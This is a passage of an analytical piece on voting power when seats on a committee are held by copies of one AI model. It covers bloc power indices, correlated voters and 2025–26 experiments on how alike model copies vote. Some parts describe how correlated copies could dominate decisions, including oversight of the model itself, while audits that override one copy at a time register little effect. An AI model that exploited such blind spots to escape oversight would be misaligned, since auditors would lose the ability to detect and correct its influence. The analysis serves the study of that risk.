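| Size of bloc | Power of the bloc or model | Member of an agreed bloc | Single copy | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.096 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 45 | 0.85 | 0.102 | 0.0094 | 0.0089 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.097 | 0.0041 | 0.0038 |
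| 100 | 0.999 | 0.080 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

As the bloc grows, a single copy's power falls almost as fast as an outsider's. An auditor who overrode the 100 copies' votes one at a time and checked whether the outcome changed would almost never see an effect. The auditor might conclude that none of the copies mattered, even though overriding all 100 votes at once would change nearly every outcome.

### Why like-minded voters gain nothing by binding themselves

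The benefit of an agreed bloc comes from disagreement inside it. Gelman shows this by calculating how far one voter can expect to move the margin. Changing one independent vote from No to Yes moves it by two votes. In an agreed bloc of three, a member moves it by six if the other two disagree and by nothing if they agree. If the other two flip fair coins, they disagree half the time, so the expected change is three votes and joining is worthwhile. If each of them votes Yes with probability 0.9, they disagree only 18% of the time. The expected change is 6 × 0.18 = 1.08 votes, which is less than the two votes the member could move alone.

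Three voters of equal weight therefore all gain from agreeing to vote as a bloc only if each pair of them disagrees more than a third of the time. They always disagree that often if each votes independently and has a probability between 0.21 and 0.79 of voting Yes. The calculation assumes that the rest of the body is about equally likely to produce any margin that the three could overturn, which is reasonable when the bloc is small compared with the usual margin. Two voters never gain from forming a bloc. Each can then move the margin by four votes, but only half the time if the partner flips a fair coin, so the expected swing is still two.

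Copies that always agree are the extreme case. If the three copies on the nine-seat committee adopted Gelman's procedure, they would vote among themselves first and then all vote with their majority. Their votes would be the same as before, so the model's power would still be 0.781. But the power of a single copy would fall from 0.234 to zero, because the other two would outvote any copy whose vote an error or an operator had changed. The internal vote can therefore protect the committee from an error in only one copy, but not from a fault that all three share.

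Gelman's result concerns power, and he notes that the results can change if one measures satisfaction instead. Like-minded voters who want a particular outcome may still benefit from a pact that makes sure the group's members turn up and do not defect. Copies that already agree get this benefit without a pact. Each of the three copies is on the winning side 89% of the time, while each member of a bloc of three formed by a pact gets the outcome it favors 70% of the time. That bloc often wins with one member voting against what that member prefers.

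### Annexation and alliance

*Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) distinguishes two ways a bloc can form. In an annexation, one voter takes over others' votes and uses them in its own interest, as when a shareholder buys other people's shares. In an alliance, the members agree to vote together and adopt an internal rule for deciding how. An annexation only has to benefit the annexer, but voters have no reason to join an alliance unless each of them gains.

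Annexation never reduces the annexer's power. Felsenthal and Machover show that when one voter annexes another, the new bloc's power is exactly the sum of the two voters' previous powers. One can repeat the step for further votes, using the power that each remaining voter has after the earlier annexations. The same arithmetic describes a nine-seat committee in which an operator gives one seat after another to copies of a model:

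| Seats held by copies | Power of the model | Power of a single copy | Power of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.273 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.234 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.156 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |

When a copy replaces an outsider, the model's power rises by the power that outsider had. For example, when copies hold two seats, an outsider has a power of 0.234, and replacing that outsider with a third copy raises the model's power from 0.547 to 0.781. A single copy's power equals the amount the last seat added. It is low in a large bloc because the model would have nearly as much power with one copy fewer.

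An alliance is harder to assess because its effect on members' power depends on how it decides its vote. Felsenthal and Machover consider six voters who need four votes to pass a motion. Each has a power of 5/16. If three of them form an alliance, the bloc has a power of 7/8. If the alliance decides by majority, each member has a power of 1/2 inside it and 1/2 × 7/8 = 7/16 in the committee, which is more than it had alone. If the alliance votes Yes only when all three agree, each member's internal power falls to 1/4 and its power in the committee to 7/32, which is less than it had alone.

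In this example the bloc's power, 7/8, is smaller than the sum of its members' former powers, 15/16, yet every member gains under the internal majority rule. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis overlooked this possibility when they criticised a study of the European Union's Council of Ministers. In that study, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece had a smaller share of the total power as a bloc than the sum of their separate shares, and Garrett and Tsebelis asked why the four governments would ever form one. Felsenthal and Machover answer that each government should compare its own power before and after, and that the sum has no useful meaning because several voters can be decisive on the same ballot. If the bloc voted whichever way at least three of its four members chose, each member would have a power of 0.133, compared with 0.113 for Italy, 0.093 for Spain, and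 0.059 each for Portugal and Greece before the alliance.

A bloc can also have more power than its members had in total, yet leave at least one of them worse off under any internal rule. In the Council as it stood in 2000, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had a power of 0.1975 as a bloc, slightly more than their separate total of 0.1951. To be at least as powerful as before, Germany needed a voting power of more than 1/2 within the bloc and the Netherlands more than 1/4, but every three-voter rule that gives Germany enough gives the Netherlands too little. If Germany had instead annexed the other two and taken over their votes, its own power would have risen from 0.113 to 0.1975.

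Copying a model is closer to annexation than to alliance. The copies adopt no internal voting rule and do not have to divide any gain in power, and an operator can add another copy without considering whether the existing ones would lose power. In a committee of n voters, an alliance whose members want to maximise their own power has a reason to stop growing at about 1.4√n members. The model has no such limit, because its power rises with every seat until it controls the committee.

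The comparison with annexation has limits. An annexer is a voter that has its own interests and decides how to use the additional votes. The copies vote together because of what they share, even if nobody intended to create a bloc. No copy commands the others, and the developer who trained them may have no interest in the ballot.

Copying a model can also create new votes, whereas buying shares leaves the total number of shares unchanged. Suppose one of nine independent voters is an AI model, and its operator adds four seats for more copies of it. The committee now has thirteen seats. The eight outsiders keep their seats, but each one's power falls from 0.273 to 0.055, while the model's rises from 0.273 to 0.930.

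Felsenthal and Machover caution against always treating a bloc as a single voter equally likely to vote Yes or No when calculating outsiders' power, because the bloc's internal rule may make Yes more or less likely. In the six-voter example, an outsider is decisive only if the bloc votes Yes and the other two outsiders vote No, so an outsider's power is one quarter of the bloc's probability of voting Yes. That power is 1/8 if the bloc decides by majority vote and 1/32 if it requires unanimity. The same caution applies to copies. Three copies that always agree and approve 90% of motions would give each outsider a power of 0.225. The bloc's own power is 7/8 in all these cases, since it depends only on the outsiders' votes.

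Outsiders can respond to a bloc of copies by forming alliances. On a nine-seat committee with three copies, the six outsiders can form two blocs of three, which raises each outsider's power from 0.156 to 0.250 and reduces the model's from 0.781 to 0.5. If all six join one alliance and settle internal ties by coin flip, each has a power of 0.3125 and the model has none. But outsiders must be willing to vote against their own judgement whenever they lose their alliance's internal vote, and an alliance of all six overrides the copies even when the copies are right.

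## Partly correlated voters

Correlation between voters ranges from none, when each flips a separate coin, to complete, when the members of a bloc always agree. Copies of a model that make their own random draws fall between these extremes, as do unrelated voters who read the same news.

Partial correlation is easiest to calculate for a committee of three. Suppose each member votes Yes half the time and every pair of members has the same correlation, ρ. A member is decisive when the other two disagree. The probability that those two agree minus the probability that they disagree is ρ, and the two probabilities add up to one, so they disagree with probability

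(1 − ρ) / 2

Each member's power falls linearly as the correlation between votes rises, from 0.5 for independent voters to zero for voters who always agree. Three copies that lean 90% one way on every proposal have votes with a correlation of 0.64, so each copy's power is 0.18. Negative correlation raises power above 0.5. If the three members never vote unanimously, the correlation is −1/3 and each member is decisive two-thirds of the time.

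With more than three voters, pairwise correlation alone no longer determines power. A member of a nine-seat committee is decisive if the other eight split evenly, and groups of eight with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often they do so. Calculating power therefore requires a model of the joint distribution of all the votes.

### A shared probability of voting Yes

Grimmett's three cases all belong to the common-probability model, in which voters choose independently on each proposal but share a probability p of voting Yes that changes between proposals. For copies with identical inputs, p comes from their model weights, while for other voters it might reflect the merits of the proposal. Stefan Klößner of Saarland University shows that even independent voters who have no contact with each other cast positively correlated votes whenever the range of possible proposals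 is unbalanced.

On a single proposal, two voters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference is (2p − 1)². If Yes and No are equally likely overall, the average of (2p − 1)² over all proposals is the correlation ρ, which is four times the variance of p.

If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, ρ is 1/3 and each voter's power is exactly 1/n. We can show this by having each voter draw a random number between 0 and 1 and vote Yes if it is below p. The other n − 1 voters' numbers and p are then n numbers drawn in the same way, so p is equally likely to take any of the n places when they are put in order. A voter is decisive only if p is in the middle, with half of the others' numbers on each side, which has probability 1/n. For 101 voters, that is about an eighth of the power under random voting.

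The mathematician Philip Straffin introduced this model in 1977 as the "homogeneity assumption", as Kaniovski recounts in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (2007). Straffin proved that under this assumption a voter's probability of being decisive equals the Shapley–Shubik index. The index was designed to divide a prize among the winners, but it therefore also measures voting power in one kind of correlated electorate. If each voter's probability of voting Yes is instead drawn independently from the same range, the probability of being decisive equals the Banzhaf measure. Straffin recommended the Shapley–Shubik index for voters who judge proposals by common standards, and the Banzhaf measure for voters who behave independently.

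Felsenthal and Machover object that the homogeneity assumption suits a body only if "all the voters are identical clones", with the same interests and the same probability p of voting Yes. This is a serious criticism of the assumption for human voters, but copies of one AI model are close to being such clones. Copies given the same input share a value of p, but they may not satisfy the other half of the assumption, that all values of p are equally likely. If the model is usually confident in its answer, p will rarely be near 1/2 and close votes will be rare. If nine copies each have a 90% chance of voting the same particular way on every proposal, each has a power of 0.0046, far below the 1/9 it would have if all values of p were equally likely.

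In large bodies, a voter's power depends on how often p is near 1/2. It is approximately f(1/2)/n, where f is the probability density of p. If p is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6, the density at 1/2 is 5 and the correlation is only 0.013. Yet in a body of 10,001 voters, each has a power of about 0.0005, one-sixteenth of the figure for random voting.

Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, gives a reason to expect the common-probability model to apply widely. Suppose the voters are interchangeable, so that the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on the number of Yes votes. Suppose also that any number of voters could be added on the same terms. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the votes follow a common-probability model for some distribution of p. Copies that receive the same input and have no contact with each other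 meet both conditions, because an operator can swap any two of them without changing anything and can always run one more.

Kirsch also calculates how often voters get the outcome they voted for. When all values of p are equally likely and n is odd, the rate is 3/4 + 1/(4n). As the body grows, this rate falls towards 3/4, while each voter's power shrinks towards zero. Under random voting, the rate falls towards 1/2.

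The effect is even larger under a supermajority rule, such as one that requires 68 of 101 votes to pass a motion. If each voter independently votes Yes or No with equal probability, the motion passes about once in 3,000 ballots. If the voters instead share a probability p of voting Yes, and all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely, then every total from 0 to 101 Yes votes is equally likely and the motion passes a third of the time.

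### One correlation, different amounts of power

A correlation of 1/3 can arise in other ways. For example, voters might all follow a single coin toss on a third of the proposals and flip separate coins on the rest. Or p might always be either 0.21 or 0.79. In a committee of three, these arrangements give each voter the same power, but in larger bodies they differ widely:

| Source of a correlation of 1/3 | Power, 3 voters | Power, 9 voters | Power, 101 voters |
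|---|---|---|---|
| All follow one coin on a third of proposals | 0.333 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| Shared p, all values equally likely | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.0099 |
| Shared p, either 0.21 or 0.79 | 0.333 | 0.054 | 0.0000000001 |

Voters who act as one on a third of ballots and independently on the rest keep most of their power, because the independent ballots are as close as under random voting. If every ballot instead leans moderately toward one side, close results almost disappear. Pairs of voters can agree equally often in both cases, so an auditor who knows only how often they agree cannot calculate anyone's power, except on a committee of three.

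### The error in the Banzhaf measure

Kaniovski asks how much the Banzhaf measure differs from a voter's true chance of being decisive when votes are correlated. He expects votes to be correlated as a rule, because voters share information, have similar preferences, collude or adjust their votes to how they think others will vote.

His method has to deal with the problem that correlations leave most of the probabilities undetermined. Eight voters can produce 256 patterns of votes, but their individual probabilities of voting Yes and their 28 pairwise correlations supply only 37 conditions, counting the requirement that all the probabilities add up to one. Among the distributions that meet these conditions, Kaniovski chooses the one closest to independent voting, measured by the sum of squared differences. If n is odd, every member votes Yes half the time and all pairs have correlation ρ,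 a member's power is

(power under random voting) × (1 − (n − 1)ρ/2)

For three voters, this again equals (1 − ρ)/2. On a nine-seat committee, a correlation of 0.1 reduces a member's power by 40%, from 0.273 to 0.164. The relative error of the Banzhaf measure grows with the number of voters, so in a body of 101, a correlation of 0.01 halves a member's power.

The formula holds only for weak correlation. On the nine-seat committee, it gives even splits zero probability when ρ is 0.25 and negative probability when ρ is higher. For n voters, the limit is ρ = 2/(n − 1), which is 0.02 for 101 voters. For stronger correlations, Kaniovski finds the closest distribution numerically.

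He also considers members who say Yes with a probability other than one half. He regards this as a more serious source of error than correlation, but his formulas indicate the reverse for small departures from one half. On a nine-seat committee of independent voters, raising the probability of Yes from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces power by 15%, much less than the 40% reduction from a correlation of 0.1.

Correlation can also change how power is distributed among members with unequal votes. In one of Kaniovski's examples, four members hold 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a motion needs six to pass. If they vote independently, their powers are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. He then sets the correlation at 0.1 between the largest member and each of the others, at 0.2 between the two middle members, and at 0.5 between each middle member and the smallest. The largest member's power drops to 0.70, a loss of about 7%,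 and each middle member's drops to 0.225, a loss of 10%. The smallest member still has no power because its one vote can never change the result.

Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, extended the comparison to all possible voting rules for up to six players. Their simulations showed that both the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index tend to overestimate power when votes are positively correlated. The Shapley–Shubik index was closer to the true probability of being decisive in most cases, and also for the Council of Ministers of the European Union. They conclude that the Banzhaf measure may be ideal for designing a constitution, but the Shapley–Shubik index is better for analysing a body that is already operating.

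The nine-seat committee shows why neither index is reliable in general. The Banzhaf measure gives each member 0.273, and the Shapley–Shubik index gives 0.111. Kaniovski's formula gives 0.219 at a correlation of 0.05, which is nearer to the Banzhaf figure, and 0.164 at a correlation of 0.1, which is nearer to the Shapley–Shubik figure. Above a correlation of about 0.15, both indices are too high.

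### Evidence from elections

Election results can test whether votes are independent, because independent votes would make large elections very close. If a million voters flipped coins, the winner's lead would typically be about 0.1% of the vote, but real leads are much larger.

Exact ties are too rare to count, so their probability has to be estimated from close elections. Gelman and colleagues note that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century was tied, but some 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. If all leads within that range are about equally likely, the chance of a tie is roughly one in 80,000. If the voters in districts of 200,000 chose at random, the chance would be around one in 1,100, and 20,000 elections would have produced about 18 ties.

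A more systematic test compares electorates of different sizes. Under random voting, the typical lead, as a share of the vote, shrinks in proportion to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues fitted a curve to state results from every US presidential election from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03. The lead is therefore slightly smaller in larger states, but it shrinks with size far more slowly than it would if people voted independently.

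The spread of the lead determines how quickly a voter's power falls as the number of voters, n, grows. If the lead is centred on zero and its distribution keeps the same shape, a voter's power is inversely proportional to n multiplied by the standard deviation of the proportional lead. In a state with 100 times as many voters, each voter would have a tenth of the power if votes were random, about one forty-eighth if the standard deviation scaled as n^−0.16, and a hundredth if it did not change with n.

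*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* repeated the test with elections to both houses of US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments. In every set of elections, the exponent was closer to zero than to −0.5. Gelman and colleagues conclude that a voter's power within a district falls roughly as 1/n, or more precisely as n to the power of about −0.9. The common-probability model predicts 1/n when p varies in the same way in districts of every size.

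To check that shared swings in opinion were responsible, they removed the swings from the presidential data. They shifted each year's results so that the national vote was even, then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random among the states. The invented states contained the same real districts, but the districts' votes no longer swung together within each state. The exponent was now −0.494, almost exactly the value for independent votes.

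Defenders of random voting reply that a constitution should treat all voters alike, whatever they do in a particular election. Gelman and colleagues agree that a model may ignore which districts currently favour which party. But a model can treat all voters alike and still include correlation, and they argue that it should if correlation appears in every electoral system they examined.

The elections in these data had thousands to millions of voters, so the results cannot be used to calculate the voting power of a member of a nine-seat committee. They are still relevant to smaller bodies because events that affect all voters may make their votes strongly correlated, even if the voters never consult one another.

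### Votes on a tree

People in the same town may vote more alike than people in the same country. Gelman and colleagues represent this with a tree. The top of the tree is a hidden variable that is Yes or No with equal probability. It branches into k more Yes-or-No variables, each of which branches into k more, and so on for d levels. The n = k^d variables at the bottom are the votes. Each variable below the top independently takes the value of the one above it with probability 1 − π and the opposite value with probability π.

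Two voters on neighbouring branches have a correlation of

ξ = (1 − 2π)²

If their nearest common ancestor is δ levels up, the correlation is ξ^δ. The variance of the average vote, counting Yes as +1 and No as −1, is

(1/n) × (1 + sum of one voter's correlations with all the others)

Each step up the tree multiplies the number of relatives at that distance by k and their correlation by ξ. The behaviour of a large electorate therefore depends on the product ξk:

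- If ξk is less than 1, distant relatives add little. The standard deviation of the average vote is proportional to 1/√n, as for independent voters, though it is larger by a constant factor.
- At the critical value, ξ = 1/k, the standard deviation is proportional to √(log n / n).
- If ξk is greater than 1, distant relatives are so numerous that they contribute more in total than near ones. The standard deviation then falls as n to the power −α, where α = −½ log ξ / log k, which is less than 1/2.

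With three branches at each node, the critical value is ξ = 1/3, which corresponds to π = 0.21. Below this value, correlation between neighbours fades quickly enough with distance that power still follows the square-root pattern as the electorate grows. Only correlation above the critical value produces results like those of real elections. With ten branches, the exponent of −0.16 from presidential elections corresponds to π = 0.15.

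A similar tree could describe AI voters. The top would be a base model, the next level its fine-tunes and the bottom their copies. On a nine-seat committee, three fine-tunes might each have three copies, with π = 0.1 at both steps. The base model then has a verdict on every proposal, each fine-tune keeps it 90% of the time, and each copy votes with its fine-tune's verdict 90% of the time. Two copies of one fine-tune have a correlation of 0.64, and copies of different fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.41. The effects of reversing one vote or one verdict are:

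| Change | Effect on the probability of passing |
|---|---|
| One copy's vote | 0.057 |
| One fine-tune's verdict, followed by its copies | 0.219 |
| The base model's verdict, followed by its fine-tunes and copies | 0.905 |

This reading of the tree is only an analogy. Gelman and colleagues modelled geography, and none of their evidence concerns AI models. Fine-tuning may leave most of a model's verdicts alone and change nearly all of those on a particular subject. It does not reverse the model's verdict on a random tenth of proposals. Two fine-tuned models can also resemble each other because their trainers used the same examples, and the tree leaves out this connection.

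Gelman and colleagues warn against taking the tree too seriously, even for elections. When they matched its exponent to the presidential data, the tree still produced typical leads that were too small. With α = 0.16, the constant multiplying the power of n can be at most 1.15 in the tree, but fitting the data requires 1.74. They also tried a different model, in which each level of the tree adds a random amount to a voter's leaning towards Yes. The variance of the average vote then falls linearly with the logarithm of n. The two fitted curves look almost identical over the range of state sizes, so one cannot tell from the election results which model is right.

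### The effective number of voters

Correlated voters are often described by an effective number, meaning the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much. It follows from the variance formula for the tree, which also holds when all pairs of voters have the same correlation. One voter's correlations with the n − 1 others then add up to (n − 1)ρ, so the variance of the average vote is

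(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent voters the variance is 1 divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives an effective number of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent voters is 1.47 for nine voters with a correlation of 0.64, and 2.94 for 101 voters with a correlation of 1/3. As more voters join, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. Rewriting the variance as ρ + (1 − ρ)/n shows why. Adding voters shrinks the second term, which comes from their separate random draws, but does not change the first, which comes from what they share.

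The effective number measures how steady the average vote is from one proposal to the next, not how much power each voter has. Each member of a committee of three independent voters has a power of 0.5. If 101 voters share a value of p and all values are equally likely, their effective number is 2.94, but each has a power of 0.0099. The other two arrangements with a correlation of 1/3 also have an effective number of 2.94, but the power of one voter is 0.053 in one and about one in eight billion in the other.

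It also cannot show who controls the outcome, because it depends only on how the votes are distributed, not on what causes them to agree.

### Copies that follow a shared signal in part

A model can have a lot of voting power even when its copies often disagree. Suppose m of n voters are copies and the rest flip independent fair coins. On each proposal, the copies' shared weights produce a signal, Yes or No with equal probability, and each copy follows it with probability f. Zwillinger (2018) describes teams the same way in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, where each member follows the leader with a fixed probability.

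Counting Yes as +1 and No as −1, a copy's average vote is 2f − 1 when the signal is Yes and the negative of that when it is No. The correlation between two copies is (2f − 1)², so the average vote is √ρ in size. When the signal is Yes, the copies contribute an expected lead of m√ρ. Each copy's vote varies around its average with variance 1 − ρ, and each outsider's vote has variance 1. The variance of the total lead is therefore

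m(1 − ρ) + (n − m) = n − mρ

Using the normal approximation, the motion passes with probability Φ(m√ρ / √(n − mρ)) if the signal is Yes and fails with the same probability if the signal is No. The power of the model, meaning here the effect of reversing the signal, is the difference between the two chances of passing:

2Φ(m√ρ / √(n − mρ)) − 1

When ρ is 1, this reduces to the formula for copies that always agree. For 21 copies among 101 voters, the figures are:

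| Correlation between copies | Copies follow the signal | Power of the model | Power of a single copy | Power of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.09 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.72 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 0.64 | 90% | 0.93 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.0073 | 0.0055 |

With a correlation of 0.09, two copies agree on 54.5% of proposals, which an observer could easily mistake for chance. But reversing the copies' shared leaning changes the probability of passing by 0.47. The expected lead scales with the square root of the correlation, and √0.09 is 0.3, so the copies shift the expected lead 30% as much as a perfectly united bloc would. Their separate errors largely cancel out.

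Making the copies slightly less alike therefore does little to limit the model's power. Reducing their correlation from 1 to 0.64 lowers the model's power only from 0.98 to 0.93, while the power of one copy rises from 0.0073 to 0.020.

The formula assumes that the signal has the same modest influence on every proposal. A correlation of 0.09 would also arise if the copies all followed the signal on 9% of proposals and flipped separate coins on the other 91%. Reversing the signal would then matter only on that 9%, where the model's power would be 0.98. Its average power over all proposals would be 0.09 × 0.98, or about 0.09, instead of 0.47. If the 9% all concerned one subject, such as the oversight of the model itself, the model would have nearly complete control of that subject despite its low average power.

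Besides reversing the signal, a developer might be able to retrain the copies to follow it more closely. If retraining could make all 21 vote as the developer wished, the effect would be 0.98, the same as for a united bloc, however correlated their votes were before.

Zwillinger instead measures such a team's power by how far its votes are "in play". A voter who is certain to vote Yes has no power on his measure, because nobody has a reason to negotiate with that voter. In his examples, a team is most powerful when its members are equally likely to follow or defy the leader. On the measure used here, reversing the leader's wishes in such a team would change nothing. Zwillinger's measure may suit a legislature in which parties bargain for uncertain votes, but it does not measure how much the result depends on what the team's members have in common.

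### Correlated outsiders

A united bloc of 60 among 1,001 voters has a power of about 0.95 if the 941 outsiders flip coins, because their lead then has a standard deviation of only 3.3% of their number. Elections suggest that large groups of outsiders seldom divide so evenly. Suppose their proportional lead has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that results such as 55% to 45% are common. The lead then has a standard deviation of 94 votes. If it still follows a normal distribution, the bloc's power is

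2Φ(60/94.1) − 1 = 0.48

A very small correlation among the outsiders is enough to halve the bloc's power. By the variance formula, a standard deviation of 0.1 for 941 voters corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.009, so two outsiders would agree on 50.45% of proposals instead of 50%.

The difference grows with the size of the body. The bloc of 2,000 among 1,000,001 voters also had a power of about 0.95, but its power would be only about 0.016 if the outsiders' proportional lead had a standard deviation of 0.1. To reach 0.95 in that case, the bloc would need about 16% of all votes, and roughly the same share in a body ten times as large.

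The same adjustment applies to copies that partly follow a signal. If any two outsiders' votes have correlation ρₒ, the variance of the outsiders' lead is (n − m)(1 + (n − m − 1)ρₒ) instead of n − m. In a group of 101 voters that includes 21 copies with a correlation of 0.64, raising the correlation between outsiders from 0 to 0.1 lowers the model's power from 0.93 to 0.47.

These figures are the same whether the outsiders tend to side with the copies or against them. The model's power depends on how often the outsiders' lead is small enough for the bloc to overturn, and a lead of 50 votes is equally hard to overturn whether it is in the bloc's favour or against it. If outsiders share some of the copies' training data, for example, they may often support the same motions, which would put the copies on the winning side more often without giving them any more power.

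Correlation among outsiders can increase the power of individual voters. In the body of 1,001, one copy in the bloc of 60 is decisive only if the outsiders vote against the other 59 copies by a margin of exactly 59. A margin that large is unusual when the outsiders flip coins, and the copy's power is 0.0041. When correlation raises the standard deviation of the outsiders' margin to 94 votes, a margin of 59 is more common, and the copy's power rises to about 0.007. An outsider's power also rises, from 0.0038 to about 0.007, because the bloc no longer decides nearly every ballot.

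## How alike copies and related models vote

The formulas for partly correlated voters need a value for ρ. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of its size for copies of one model, altered versions of a model, and models from different developers. Hardly any of these experiments involved a committee voting Yes or No on proposals. Most used exam questions with known answers, and researchers often measured quantities other than vote correlations.

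### Agreement and correlation

The simplest of these quantities is the rate of agreement, which can be high even for uncorrelated voters if most questions are easy. Suppose two unrelated committee members consider 400 proposals, nearly all of them routine, and each independently approves 95%:

| | Second member votes Yes | Second member votes No |
|---|---|---|
| First member votes Yes | 361 | 19 |
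| First member votes No | 19 | 1 |

The two members agree on 362 of the 400 proposals, or 90.5%. But their votes have zero correlation, because the first member approves 95% of the proposals that the second approves (361 of 380) and 95% of those that the second rejects (19 of 20). If each voted Yes half the time, the same rate of agreement would mean a correlation of 0.81.

### Copies with the same input

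In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) ran the experiment closest to a ballot among copies. They used two models to predict how Americans had voted in the presidential elections of 2012 (3,793 respondents), 2016 (1,978) and 2020 (5,141). Each prompt described one respondent to a national survey, including race, gender, age, education and ideology, and the model had to name one of the two main candidates. They ran every prompt five times with the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of text, set to 0.7.

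Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the same candidate in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents, depending on the election. Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so for 84% to 90%. One can treat the five runs as five copies voting on the same motion. Six of the ten pairs of runs agree in a four-to-one split, and four agree in a three-to-two split. On average, two Claude runs therefore agreed on more than 99.5% of respondents, and two Llama runs on between 90% and 96%. If the predicted votes divide about evenly between the parties, the correlation between two runs' votes is at least 0.99 for Claude and between 0.81 and 0.92 for Llama.

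These figures also put an upper bound on the power of a single copy. On a committee of five copies, a vote is decisive only if it is one of the three in a three-to-two split, so a copy's power is three-fifths of the probability of such a split. Even if every disagreement among the runs were three to two, one copy's power would be at most 0.0042 for Claude and 0.096 for Llama, compared with 0.375 under random voting. Copies of Claude are therefore very close to the copies in the earlier examples that always agree.

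The copies also repeated one another's mistakes. Each model predicted about 85% of votes correctly in the 2020 sample. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in all three elections. Using the majority prediction from five runs did not detectably reduce either model's largest error for a racial or ethnic group.

These votes were predictions about other people, and all five runs received the same description. Copies that read different documents would probably agree less often. Still, the result shows that random draws alone can produce little variation, even at a fairly high temperature.

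### Varying the instructions

Repeated runs are more useful when a model makes occasional slips. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small Llama and Qwen models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge. A majority vote over repeated answers was right 53.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for a single reasoned answer. A vote can remove a slip that only a few copies make, so it should be more accurate if the copies' errors are made less alike.

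Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried to do this by giving the copies different instructions. The test was the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. The system made up to eight attempts at each problem with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and submitted the answer that won a vote in which confident attempts counted for more. Normally all the attempts used the same prompt. In the experiment, some were instead told to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to identify the type of problem before solving it.

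| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight with the original prompt | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each prompt | 38 |

The scores show no visible benefit from varying the prompts. They are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity made performance worse, because each mixture ran only once and the baseline ranged from 34 to 42. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 on its first run and then 38 and 34. Varying the prompts also failed to help at a temperature of 0.5, where the random draws provide less variety. An equal mixture of the four prompts scored 36 at that temperature, compared with 38 for the original prompt alone.

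The experiment does not show why. The alternative prompts may not have removed the shared errors, or they may have made errors less alike but more frequent. The three alternatives scored 37, 39 and 36 when each was used alone for all eight attempts. In either case, every prompt was run on the same weights, and the model's ability to solve a problem did not depend much on how it was instructed to begin.

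Nitarach offers another explanation, which is that the attempts were already uncorrelated. The paper estimates a correlation separately for each problem from the number of correct attempts, v, out of N:

(v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²) / ((v/N)(1 − v/N))

The paper's 19 estimates depend only on the number of attempts, N, because the formula simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whatever the value of v. The estimate is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.067 for sixteen. If four of eight attempts are correct, for example, 12 of the 56 ordered pairs contain two correct attempts, or 21.4%, while the square of one half is 25%. The formula turns this gap into −0.143, and it gives the same value if six of the eight are correct. The paper takes its negative estimates to mean that diverse prompts had no correlation left to remove, but the formula gives a negative value whatever the results. The calculation also leaves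 out every problem on which all the attempts were right or all were wrong, where the copies were most alike.

Measuring a correlation of this kind requires pooling the answers to many questions, because the copies' random draws on any single question are independent.

### Teams of agents

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the pooled correlation for teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The copies answered each question separately, then revised their answers twice. In a debate, each copy saw the other copies' answers before revising. In one control condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer, and in another it saw answers to unrelated questions. The tests included MMLU-Hard, with 724 four-option questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level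 science questions.

The correlations below measure how closely two copies match in being right or wrong across all the questions in a test. The formula given earlier converts these correlations into effective numbers of voters.

| 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Correlation, MMLU-Hard | Effective number | Correlation, GPQA | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 0.957 | 1.04 | 0.923 | 1.08 |
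| After debate | 0.916 | 1.09 | 0.912 | 1.09 |
| After seeing their own answers | 0.865 | 1.15 | 0.833 | 1.19 |
| After seeing irrelevant answers | 0.794 | 1.25 | 0.662 | 1.49 |

Thirty copies that had never seen one another's answers were worth little more than one voter, because over hundreds of questions they nearly always got the same ones right and the same ones wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent sampling has a correlation of zero "by construction", but this is true only of the random draws on a single question.

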